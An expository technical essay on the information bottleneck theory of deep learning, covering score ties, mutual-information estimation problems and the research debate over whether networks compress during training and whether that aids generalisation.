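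If the copies differ on a few inputs in the data, the scores can differ too, but only slightly. Suppose Y always equals the first bit and the copies differ on 1% of inputs. Reading the first bit still gives 1 bit of relevance, while reading the second gives 0.919. If the copies differ on only one input in a thousand, reading the second gives 0.989, and an estimate from a sample could easily miss the difference.

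### Three bits and their parity

The networks in the duplicate-bit example would give different outputs on the missing inputs, but two networks can also work differently and agree on every input. Let X be three independent fair bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let Y be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. XOR gives the parity of two bits. One network computes x₁ XOR x₂ in its hidden layer and passes x₃ along. The other passes x₁ along and computes x₂ XOR x₃. Both then take the XOR of their two hidden values, which gives the correct parity for all eight inputs.

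Each hidden layer has four equally likely values, so its complexity is 2 bits, and its relevance is 1 bit. The two layers are not re-encodings of each other, because the first has the same value for 000 and 110 and the second does not. They get the same score because exchanging x₁ and x₃ turns one layer into the other without changing the distribution of the inputs or their parity. But the networks combine different bits first, and setting one hidden value to 0 would affect their outputs differently.

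Other hidden layers also allow a network to compute the parity, and the score separates some of them:

| Hidden layer | Complexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The parity itself | 1 | 1 |
| The number of ones | 1.81 | 1 |
| x₁ XOR x₂, and x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, and x₂ XOR x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| One codeword for all even inputs, a separate one for each odd input | 2 | 1 |
| A lookup table with one codeword per input | 3 | 1 |

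The number of ones is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.81 bits. Someone who measured exactly 2 bits in a hidden layer could conclude that the layer contains neither a count of ones nor a lookup table. Measuring the final output would not distinguish the networks, because it is the parity in every case and carries 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label.

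Ruling mechanisms out in this way is useful, but a matching score is much weaker evidence. There are 15 ways to group the four even inputs and 15 ways to group the four odd ones, so 225 deterministic groupings preserve the parity, but they have only 13 different complexities. Eleven groupings have a complexity of 2 bits. Sixteen have a complexity of 1.81 bits, and only one of them counts ones. A layer with a complexity of 3 bits isn't necessarily a lookup table, because a layer that copies the three input bits has the same score.

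### What the score depends on

The two scores, complexity and relevance, depend only on the joint distribution of X, T and Y. Two networks that assign the same codewords to the inputs in the data therefore get the same scores, however many steps they take and whichever neurons they use. Different distributions can also give the same pair of scores, as happened with the parity layers.

The score also does not depend on how the rest of the network uses T. Suppose a layer encodes the label perfectly, but the network's output comes from a connection that bypasses the layer. The layer's relevance is as high as it can be, but deleting the layer would not change the output. In a more ordinary network, the next layer may be unable to extract the information in T. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) attributes several weaknesses of the method to the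 fact that mutual information does not depend on which family of predictors will use the representation.

The best defence of the bottleneck is that a criterion for representations need not identify the algorithms that produce them. Someone who wants a compact summary of a collection of documents may not care which steps produced it, and for that purpose the invariance is an advantage. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a measure of content should not change when we reorder them. Amjad and Geiger argue that information-theoretic compression is not sufficient to produce simple decision rules or robustness, but they do not call it an inadequate measure.

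I think this defence works for questions about how much a representation contains. It has limits even for questions about content, because the duplicate-bit networks have the same score although one represents the animal and the other the background. A defender could reply that the animal and the background are equivalent in these data, and that anyone who cares about the difference should collect data in which they vary separately. That is reasonable, but the defender is then conceding that the score on the original data does not determine what the network will do on other data.

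Requiring full sufficiency still does not identify a network's mechanism. Shalizi and Crutchfield call their groups of inputs causal states. They recommend the bottleneck for lossy compression and causal states for representing the intrinsic computation or causal structure of a natural process. For the parity of three bits, the causal states are the inputs with an even number of 1s and the inputs with an odd number. Every network that computes the parity correctly has an output that matches these two groups, whichever bits it combined first.

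### Several explanations of one network

It may also be unrealistic to expect any criterion to single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined the criteria of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. These criteria use much more detail about a network's internals than a pair of mutual informations does. They studied networks small enough to enumerate very large numbers of candidate explanations.

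Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute the XOR of two bits. They studied it in two ways:

- They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the whole job alone. They removed everything outside each candidate part and checked whether it still computed XOR. This left 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron in a circuit so that the gates matched the activations, and found 536 valid assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
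- They started from two logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could play the part of each formula's intermediate values. For a perfect match, copying the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another had to change the output exactly as the formula predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

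Part of this variety has the same source as the duplicate-bit tie. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. In some of them, a neuron receives two values: the first is 1 unless both of the original bits are 1, and the second is 1 only if both are 0. The second value is therefore never 1 when the first is 0, so "output 1 if either value is 1" and "copy the first value" give the same output on all the data. The list includes both gates as interpretations of that neuron.

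This result supports the defence only in part, because the two kinds of ambiguity are different. It does seem unfair to reject the bottleneck merely for not identifying a single explanation, when methods that intervene on individual neurons can't narrow thousands of explanations down to one. But Méloux and colleagues found many simplified descriptions of one network, whose weights fix what happens when any of its parts changes, while the bottleneck gives equal scores to separate networks that respond differently to the same change. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network. The score does not meet that standard in the duplicate-bit example, because it doesn't help predict the response to 01.

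Language models show a similar ambiguity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, replaced the activations of groups of 12 neurons in three small models with those from a related question, which often changed the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two smaller sets with no neuron in common could each change it.

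Different circuits can still implement the same mechanism, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a sequence from earlier in the text. They varied how common the words in the sequence were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. They concluded that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable subnetworks.

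They also checked that their tests could find a real difference. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. One rule was to copy the answer from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The tests detected this difference, although they had found none between rare and common words.

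## Can the scores be measured in a real network?

In the examples so far, the inputs had known probabilities, so complexity and relevance followed from the definitions. For a real network, researchers have only a sample of inputs, and the activations are real numbers. Relevance is less of a problem, because in classification it cannot exceed H(Y). Complexity has no such limit, and in an ordinary network it is usually either infinite or a constant that depends only on the number of inputs.

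### Why complexity is infinite

A deterministic network always gives the same T for the same X, so I(X;T) is the entropy of T. Suppose T is a single activation that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Learning which half of the range it lies in gives 1 bit, learning which quarter gives 2, and learning which 1,024th gives 10. Each halving adds another bit, and the range can be halved forever, so I(X;T) is infinite.

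Amjad and Geiger proved that the same happens in almost all networks with smooth activation functions. (The activation function is what a neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.) Their theorem has two conditions:

- At least part of the distribution of X has a continuous density on a bounded region.
- The activation function either has a continuous and strictly positive slope, like tanh and the sigmoid, or changes distances only by limited factors, like the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant.

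I(X;T) is then infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as a layer whose weights are all zero, take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so the probability of choosing one at random is zero.

The proof measures how fast a layer's entropy grows as we round its activations to an ever finer grid. With cells of width 1/m, the entropy of an input with n continuous coordinates grows like n log m. Almost any weight matrix preserves the coefficient of log m, or lowers it to the number of neurons in the layer if that is smaller. The activation function doesn't change it. A layer's entropy therefore grows at least like d log m, where d is the width of the narrowest layer up to that point. Since d is at least 1, the entropy has no limit, so even a two-neuron layer that receives a 784-pixel image has infinite complexity.

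The theorem does not always apply to networks that use the ordinary ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative value. If the inputs lie in separate regions and the network maps each region to a single value, T has only a few values and its complexity is finite. But a small change to the weights then usually leaves the score unchanged, because complexity changes only when values merge or split.

The theorem implies that every layer of a smooth network, trained or untrained, has the same infinite complexity. All these layers therefore tie on complexity, which adds to the ties described in the previous section.

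Treating the dataset as the whole population does not help much. If its N inputs are the only possible ones and are equally likely, H(X) is log₂ N. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a network with strictly increasing activation functions gives different activations to different inputs for almost all weights. The complexity, I(X;T), then equals H(X), and the relevance equals I(X;Y). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 measurements used an artificial dataset of 4,096 inputs, so the true complexity was 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

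Computers round activations, so the infinity is an idealisation, but the rounding is too fine to matter. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, calculated complexity at this precision for the same dataset and found that it barely fell from layer to layer.

### Sorting activations into bins

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each neuron into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. The entropy of the binned activations is finite and approaches the true complexity as the bins shrink. But for a deterministic network the true complexity is infinite or constant, so any changes in the binned value result from the binning.

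For example, suppose one neuron receives eight equally likely inputs, four from each class. At first the activations are spread out, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.32 and 0.45 for one class and 0.55, 0.68, 0.85 and 0.95 for the other. Later they form two clusters, at 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045 and at 0.955, 0.965, 0.975 and 0.985. The true complexity is 3 bits both times, because all eight values differ.

| Bin width | Estimate when spread out (bits) | Estimate when clustered (bits) |
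|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 |

With a bin width of 0.1, the network seems to have discarded 2 bits, but with a width of 0.5 or 0.01 it seems to have discarded none. The binned estimate measures how close together the activations are relative to the bin width.

Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier studies of deterministic networks had been measuring this clustering. To test the idea, they added random noise to the neurons so that the network's true complexity could change. In these noisy networks, the entropy of the binned activations differed in value from an accurate estimate of I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. Both fell when the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together. When the weights were constrained in a way that kept tight clusters from forming, neither fell.

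*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) extends the geometric interpretation to other estimators and adds shrinking activations as a second cause of apparent information loss. Halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the bin width, so a layer can appear to lose information only because its weights have become smaller. True mutual information would not change, because halving is a bijection. A binned estimate may therefore differ between two networks whose true scores are equal, but the difference reflects the scale or spacing of their activations.

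Another common method, kernel density estimation, treats each activation vector as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud of width σ. Geiger reproduces a formula that Saxe and colleagues used in their 2018 reply to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. It gives an upper bound on the complexity of the blurred activations:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|t_i-t_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

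Here tᵢ is the activation vector for input i. The formula depends on the network only through the distances between these vectors. If the vectors for 512 inputs form four tight clusters of equal size that are far apart, each inner average is 1/4 and the result is 2 bits. If all 512 vectors are far apart, the result is 9 bits.

Binned estimates can violate the data-processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 2 neurons feeds a layer of 12, and the binned estimate of complexity was higher in the 12-neuron layer throughout training. This is probably because 12 neurons have many more possible combinations of bins.

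Estimates of relevance can also be wrong. Geiger mentions a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.93% and an estimated relevance of about 1 bit in its last layer. If both figures refer to the same images and the ten digits are equally common, the relevance must be at least 3.03 bits by Fano's inequality. Geiger suggests that σ was too large or that there was too little data.

Binning does not always detect clustering either. Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron in a convolutional network, a common design for images, only two bins. The estimate still stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits for 10,000 images, in all layers and throughout training. A wide layer has so many combinations of bins that nearly every image gets its own. But when they measured the distances between activations, they found that images of the same digit had moved closer together in the later layers.

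Geiger still considers the binned information plane useful as a two-number summary of a layer's geometry. Read this way, results from different estimators are not comparable, even if the axes have the same labels, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether a layer compresses without contradicting each other.

### Adding noise

If T includes noise with a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, complexity becomes finite for bounded activations. It then measures how well someone could use the noisy activations to tell the inputs apart.

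Goldfeld and colleagues demonstrate this with a single tanh neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. At the start, the weight is zero and all four outputs coincide, so complexity is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and complexity reaches 2 bits if the inputs are equally likely and all four outputs are fully distinguishable. As the weight grows further, the first three outputs move close together at the flat end of the tanh function. Once the noise hides the differences between them, complexity falls to 0.81 bits. With much stronger noise, those three outputs are never distinguishable, so complexity rises without falling afterwards. The choice of noise level σ can therefore determine whether compression appears.

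Where the noise is added also matters. If researchers add it only to a copy of the activations used for measurement, the next layer still receives the exact values. The result is then weak evidence of what the network can use, because later layers may depend on differences that the noise has hidden. Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network, both during and after training. Later layers then lose the information, and the true mutual information values satisfy the data-processing inequality.

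Adding noise means that the measurement describes a different network. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call noisy networks a reasonable proxy for deterministic ones, and the evidence supports this for weak noise. Goldfeld and colleagues trained versions of an MNIST classifier that differed only in the noise. The deterministic version made 50 errors on average, compared with 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2, and 2,200 at σ = 0.5. The weakly noisy networks also had internal representations similar to those of the deterministic one.

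Weak noise makes estimation harder, however. Goldfeld and colleagues developed an estimator whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the width of the layer. No estimator can avoid this exponential growth for all distributions. For a network whose widest hidden layer had ten neurons, guaranteeing an error below about 1.2 bits would have required four billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used four million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. They also sometimes chose stronger noise than was best for the network so that the estimate would be accurate.

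### Quantising the network

Lorenzen and colleagues had the network round each activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) during training, before passing it on. Unlike binning after the fact, this discards no differences that the network still uses, because the next layer receives only the rounded value.

They first used the 4,096-input dataset from 2017. Because it contains every possible input, they could count the patterns and calculate complexity and relevance exactly. The exact values were generally higher than the binned estimates. In the tanh network, only the last two layers had a complexity noticeably below the maximum. With 4-bit activations, the layers were easier to tell apart, but the network fitted the data less well.

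The exact tanh results had much the same overall shape as binned estimates for an ordinary network with 256 bins. Binned estimates can therefore be close, but only the exact calculation can show when they are. Lorenzen and colleagues also repeated the binned measurements with 30, 100 and 256 bins. For the ReLU network, 30 bins were too few, and the estimated relevance did not fall from layer to layer as it should.

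For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues needed an unusually narrow network to get informative values. Its hidden layers had 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, and its accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks with wider layers were over 95% accurate, but almost all their layers had maximum complexity even at 8 bits. So few images shared a pattern that the measurement could not distinguish one layer from another. They concluded that the bottleneck, even when computed exactly, is a limited tool for analysing deep learning.

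The MNIST calculation is exact for the images in the dataset, treated as the whole population. The values may differ for other handwritten digits, and Lorenzen and colleagues say they leave out this uncertainty. A layer of eight 8-bit neurons has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, but MNIST has only 70,000 images.

### Counting patterns in a sample

The most direct way to estimate the complexity of a layer with discrete activations is to count how often each activation pattern occurs in N samples and use these frequencies as probabilities. The estimate is highest when every sample has a different pattern. Each pattern then has a frequency of 1/N, and the estimate is log₂ N bits. With 1,000 samples, the estimate cannot exceed 9.97 bits, even if the layer's true entropy is a thousand bits.

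Nothnagel and Geiger tested this method in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (May 2026), using artificial data with a known entropy. They generated 1,000 samples from between 1 and 20 independent binary units, each on with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The true entropy rises in a straight line as units are added, but the estimates began to fall short at about seven or eight units and eventually levelled off at log₂ N.

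The estimate gets worse gradually as the number of units grows. For units that are on half the time, direct calculation gives an expected estimate of 6.9 bits for seven units, 7.8 for eight and 9.2 for ten. For twenty units, the estimate is still just under 10 bits, half the true value.

Nothnagel and Geiger use a result by Wu and Yang that the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly as k²/(log k)², where k is the number of possible patterns. They estimate that 800 samples are enough for about seven binary neurons and 10,000 for about ten. Each neuron beyond ten more than triples the requirement. The rule gives about 2.7 billion samples for the 20-neuron layers that Raj, Nayak and Kalyani had measured in binary networks, but MNIST has only tens of thousands.

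This rule covers the worst case, and fewer samples are enough if a layer uses only a few of its possible patterns. But the true entropy is unknown beforehand, and an estimate close to log₂ N suggests that the method has reached its limit. Nothnagel and Geiger found such estimates in earlier studies, at least for early layers and early stages of training. They expect better estimators to handle slightly wider layers, but not the networks now in use.

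Too few samples also distort relevance, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a layer consists of 100 random bits that have nothing to do with the image, so its true relevance is zero. In a sample of 1,000 images, every pattern will almost certainly be unique, so each one seems to determine the label. The estimated relevance is then the full entropy of the labels, and the noise layer would appear in the same place on the information plane as a layer that copies the input.

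### Bounds from trained models

A fourth approach replaces an unknown distribution with a model. To bound relevance, researchers can train a classifier to predict the label from T. Its cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, cannot be less than H(Y|T). Therefore

$$I(T;Y) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

If there are ten equally common classes and the classifier's cross-entropy is 0.5 bits, relevance is at least 3.32 − 0.5 = 2.82 bits. This bound holds for the cross-entropy over the whole distribution, which researchers should estimate on data the classifier has not seen. The bound measures how much information this classifier can extract, and a better one might extract more.

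For complexity, researchers can bound the true value from above with a reference distribution r(t) of their choice:

$$I(X;T) \le \sum_x p(x)\, D[\,p(t|x)\,\|\,r(t)\,]$$

The bound exceeds the true complexity by the divergence between the actual distribution of T and r. It is useful only for noisy networks, since the bound and the true complexity are both infinite in a smooth deterministic one. Amjad and Geiger point out that this kind of bound changes under bijections, unlike mutual information, and favours compact representations, so it also depends partly on geometry.

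A lower bound on complexity can come from a model that reconstructs the input from T. Geiger cites Darlow and Storkey, who used an image generator for this and acknowledged that it measures only the information the generator can use. Another option, MINE, trains a network to give high scores to matching pairs of X and T and low scores to shuffled pairs. The bound is the average score of the matching pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^score over the shuffled pairs. A rare shuffled pair with a very high score can dominate the second average. A sample may well miss that pair, and the estimated bound can then be too high.

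McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit for every method of this kind. Suppose a method returns a number that is a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. Then for N ≥ 50 samples, with a probability of at least 96%, the number is at most

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is 1.44 bits, so the limit is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 34 bits for 10,000. A method would need at least 90 trillion samples to certify 100 bits. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a proof that MINE needs far fewer samples.

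The limit exists because samples from very different distributions can look alike. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably contain no repeats, whether there are 100 N² possible values or vastly more. A method that guarantees a lower bound for every distribution must allow for the smaller number, so it cannot report much more than the logarithm of N².

Relevance to a few classes is far below this limit, so the theorem does not prevent useful guarantees for it. The theorem also does not rule out accurate estimates of large quantities that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to a variable on its own and another to the same variable given its partner, then subtracting the second model's cross-entropy from the first's. On Gaussian data with a true value of 153 bits, this method gave 150 bits. The lower-bound methods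 gave between 7 and 89 bits, even though McAllester and Stratos had tuned those methods' settings using the true value.

But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. On randomly paired news articles, where the true value should be zero, the method gave −2.4 bits. When the true mutual information is unknown, there is no general way to tell how large the error is.

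### Which measurements to trust

Relevance is the easier score to measure. For a classifier with few classes, a lower bound from unseen data is trustworthy, and if the classifier is accurate, the bound is close to the maximum, H(Y). If T is just the predicted class, counting gives reliable values for both scores.

The strongest case for measuring complexity is a quantised network with so few possible inputs that researchers can run all of them, as in Lorenzen and colleagues' results on the 4,096 inputs. Counting is also reliable for binary layers of up to about ten neurons with 10,000 samples. Nothnagel and Geiger stayed within such limits for most of the 375 networks they trained to study compression. For networks with built-in noise, estimates are credible if the layers are narrow and adding samples doesn't change the values.

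Binned and kernel estimates for ordinary networks are reliable at most as measures of geometry, and they can be compared only when they use the same estimator at the same scale. None of these methods can determine how far a layer with hundreds of real-valued neurons lies to the right of the information curve.

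## Do networks compress as they train, and does that help them generalise?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that small networks first fit their labels and then spend most of their training discarding information about the input. They believed this second phase is largely why deep networks perform well on new data.

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning combines three claims: that networks compress as they train, that compression accompanies good generalisation, and that it causes it. Finding a compression phase in every network would establish only the first claim. If the networks that compressed most also did best on new data, that would establish the second, but some other feature of the training could still cause both.

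### Two phases in a small network

The 2017 task has 12 binary inputs, one for each point in a set spread evenly over a sphere. The label depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere turns, so the 4,096 possible patterns fall into 64 groups. A little noise makes the label slightly uncertain, and the input carries roughly 0.99 bits of information about it.

The networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small random batches of examples. They used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or other explicit safeguard against overfitting. They measured the layers with the 30 bins per neuron described earlier,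 and repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with new starting weights and a new random choice of training patterns.

When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, relevance rose in every layer for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). From about epoch 350, complexity fell slowly for thousands of epochs. The 50 networks followed similar paths on the information plane and ended near the same points.

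Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in complexity to noise in the training method. Each batch gives a slightly different change to the weights. Early in training, the average change is much larger than the differences between batches, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. Once the error is small, the average change almost vanishes and the weights move at random among settings that keep the error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this random movement, which they called diffusion, maximises the entropy of the weights and with it H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains when T is known. Since H(X) is fixed, complexity must then fall.

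They used the same idea to explain why depth helps. If diffusion takes time exponential in the amount of compression, splitting the compression across several layers is much faster than doing it all in one. In suitable units, compressing by 6 in a single layer takes e⁶, or about 403, steps, while three layers that each compress by 2 take 3 × e², or about 22. In their experiments, a network with one hidden layer still had poor relevance after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers reached full relevance within 400. But deeper networks can also compute functions that shallow ones of similar width cannot, so the speed-up is not specific evidence for diffusion.

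Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared the trained layers with the information curve. They put each layer's forecasts, p(y|t), into the first of the three IB equations and found the β for which the resulting p(t|x) came closest to the layer's own. All five layers they tested were close to the curve, and the curve's slope near each one matched 1/β. Closeness alone is weak evidence on this task because relevance cannot exceed 0.99 bits. A layer with a relevance of 0.97 bits is therefore at most 0.02 bits below the curve, however much information it keeps about the input. The matching slopes are more informative, but they describe the binned activations, which the network never uses.

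In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 experiments, compression accompanied better generalisation when training data was plentiful and worse generalisation when it was scarce. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers lost much of their information about the label during the compression phase. They measured this information over all the patterns, so the loss means worse predictions on new inputs. They attributed the overfitting largely to compression.

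They also concluded that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless, because many different networks perform almost equally well and have almost the same scores. This doesn't follow, since the two parity networks described earlier also have equal scores, yet each of their hidden neurons has a definite role.

### Saturation instead of noise

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an update of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all three parts of the theory: the two phases, their link to generalisation and their origin in gradient noise. They reran the 2017 experiment with its original code and saw the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the more common activation function, complexity rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. For this measurement, they divided the range of activations over the whole of training into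 100 bins. On MNIST, with larger networks and a kernel estimator, the tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used sigmoid neurons.

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a single neuron. Its input is Gaussian with variance 1, and it multiplies the input by a weight before applying tanh or ReLU. Sorting its output into bins of width 1/15, which means 30 bins for tanh, gives these values for the binned complexity in bits:

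| Weight | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

With a small weight, the tanh outputs cluster around zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over all 30 bins. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into the two end bins and the estimate approaches 1 bit. Neurons that behave like this at large values are said to saturate. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for the negative half of the inputs, but its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows, so its estimate has no upper limit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so a tanh network's binned estimate rises and then falls even without noise, although the fall occurs only in that estimate.

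Saxe and colleagues then removed the noise from training by using full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. This left no randomness that could make the weights diffuse. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not. The shift from large average gradients to mostly random ones also appeared in networks that never compressed. In these networks, at least, compression does not require noise, and the shift to mostly random gradients does not reliably produce it.

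They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Diffusion may make the weights vary widely from one training run to another, but that does not imply a high H(X|T), which measures how uncertain the inputs remain given the activations of a single trained network.

To separate compression from generalisation, they added linear networks, which apply no activation function. With Gaussian inputs, they could calculate complexity exactly once they assumed some noise in the hidden layer for the purpose of measurement. Across their experiments, all four combinations occurred:

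- On the original task, tanh networks compressed and generalised well.
- With only 30% of the patterns for training, tanh networks compressed and overfitted.
- ReLU networks, and some linear ones, generalised well without compressing.
- A linear network with 100 inputs and 100 training examples overfitted badly without compressing.

These cases show that measured compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. The two could still be correlated, since four kinds of network are too few to show much about what is typical.

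A simple example also gives reason to expect only a loose link between compression and generalisation. A linear network has one hidden neuron, which multiplies a Gaussian input of variance 1 by w, and an output neuron that divides by w. The output equals the input for every nonzero w, so these networks generalise identically. But if the measurement adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden neuron, the neuron's complexity is ½ log₂(1 + w²), which is 0.5 bits for w = 1 and 3.3 bits for w = 10. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks with this property.

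One of their experiments is more favourable to the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the target and 70 that were noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the useful inputs grew. The gain outweighed the loss, so this loss was not visible in I(X;T), the total information about the inputs, which never fell. The network learned to ignore the noise while it was fitting the target, rather than in a later phase.

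### Looking for compression with other measurements

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to the way Saxe and colleagues measured ReLU networks. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so if one set of bins covers all of them, some layers' activations fall almost entirely into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for every layer and epoch so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. For the kernel method, they scaled the noise to the layer's largest activation.

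They trained 50 networks with each of several activation functions on the 2017 task. Some ReLU networks now compressed, some only gained information, and others barely changed, although they differed only in their starting weights. In some networks, compression came before fitting. Averaged over the 50 ReLU networks, complexity stayed roughly constant. Networks with ELU, Swish or centred softplus did compress on average, though less than tanh networks. Like ReLU, these three functions do not saturate at both ends, so compression does not require double saturation.

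Others have also reported compression with ReLU. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several such results. Noshad and Hero, for example, used an estimator that combines binning with random hashing, and found compression in both fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST. But the overall record is inconsistent. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's 2020 review, six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Six of the 20 argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. One of those, by Shwartz-Ziv himself and Alemi, examined infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks and found no compression phase, although overfitting did appear as rising complexity and falling relevance.

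Most of these disagreements concern the geometry of the activations. Bins that adapt to each layer remove the effect of scale, so a fall in Chelombiev and colleagues' estimates probably means that the activations formed clusters. Their result is reasonable evidence against the claim that only saturating networks compress in this geometric sense, but it does not support the earlier claim that the networks lose information.

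Networks with discrete activations avoid this ambiguity, but results from them also conflict. Lorenzen and colleagues calculated complexity exactly for quantised networks. On the 2017 task, they found compression in the hidden layers of tanh networks but not ReLU networks. On MNIST, their 8-bit ReLU network compressed a little. Geiger also describes work by Nguyen and Choi on networks whose neurons switch on at random, with probabilities set by the previous layer. The complexity of these networks can be computed precisely, and it rose throughout training, even when a version of the bottleneck objective penalised it.

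Weight decay produces compression more reliably than ordinary training does. Chelombiev and colleagues found that it made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, while test accuracy kept rising instead of falling from overfitting. But smaller weights can reduce overfitting whether or not they also bring activations closer together, so the experiment does not show whether compression improved generalisation or was only a side effect of weight decay.

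When Chelombiev and colleagues compared individual networks, accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the last layer, which outputs a probability for each class, but not with compression in the hidden layers. Geiger's explanation is that as a network becomes more confident, its output probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and form fewer distinct patterns. A network that has learned the task well will therefore tend to have a compressed output, and the compression could be a result of its success.

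Even at the output, whether a network compresses during training depends on how T is defined. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar defined T as only the predicted class. Its entropy rose during training in every architecture they tried, and they proved a lower bound on it that increases with training time. An untrained network may assign nearly all images to one class, which gives an entropy close to 0 bits, while a trained network that predicts ten classes equally often has an entropy of 3.32 bits.

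### Networks that keep everything

If generalisation required the hidden layers to discard information, a network that discarded none should perform badly. *i-RevNet* (2018) tests this with an image classifier whose input can be reconstructed exactly from the activations of its last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, it was as accurate as a standard, non-invertible ResNet with a similar number of layers.

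Invertible networks are built from steps that can be undone. In a simple version, a layer splits its activations into two parts, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F can be any function the network learns. The next layer can compute F(b) from b and subtract it to recover a. F doesn't have to be invertible, so the layer can still perform complicated calculations.

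In an i-RevNet, the layers up to the last convolutional one are bijections of the image, so they all have the same complexity and relevance. For 50,000 different, equally likely images, that complexity is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Yet in the i-RevNet experiments, images became progressively better separated by class in deeper layers.

Ordinary image classifiers come close to this. According to Geiger's review, their convolutional layers generally keep the images in a dataset distinct throughout training. The i-RevNet result is stronger because it guarantees a usable inverse, not only distinct activations for a particular set of images.

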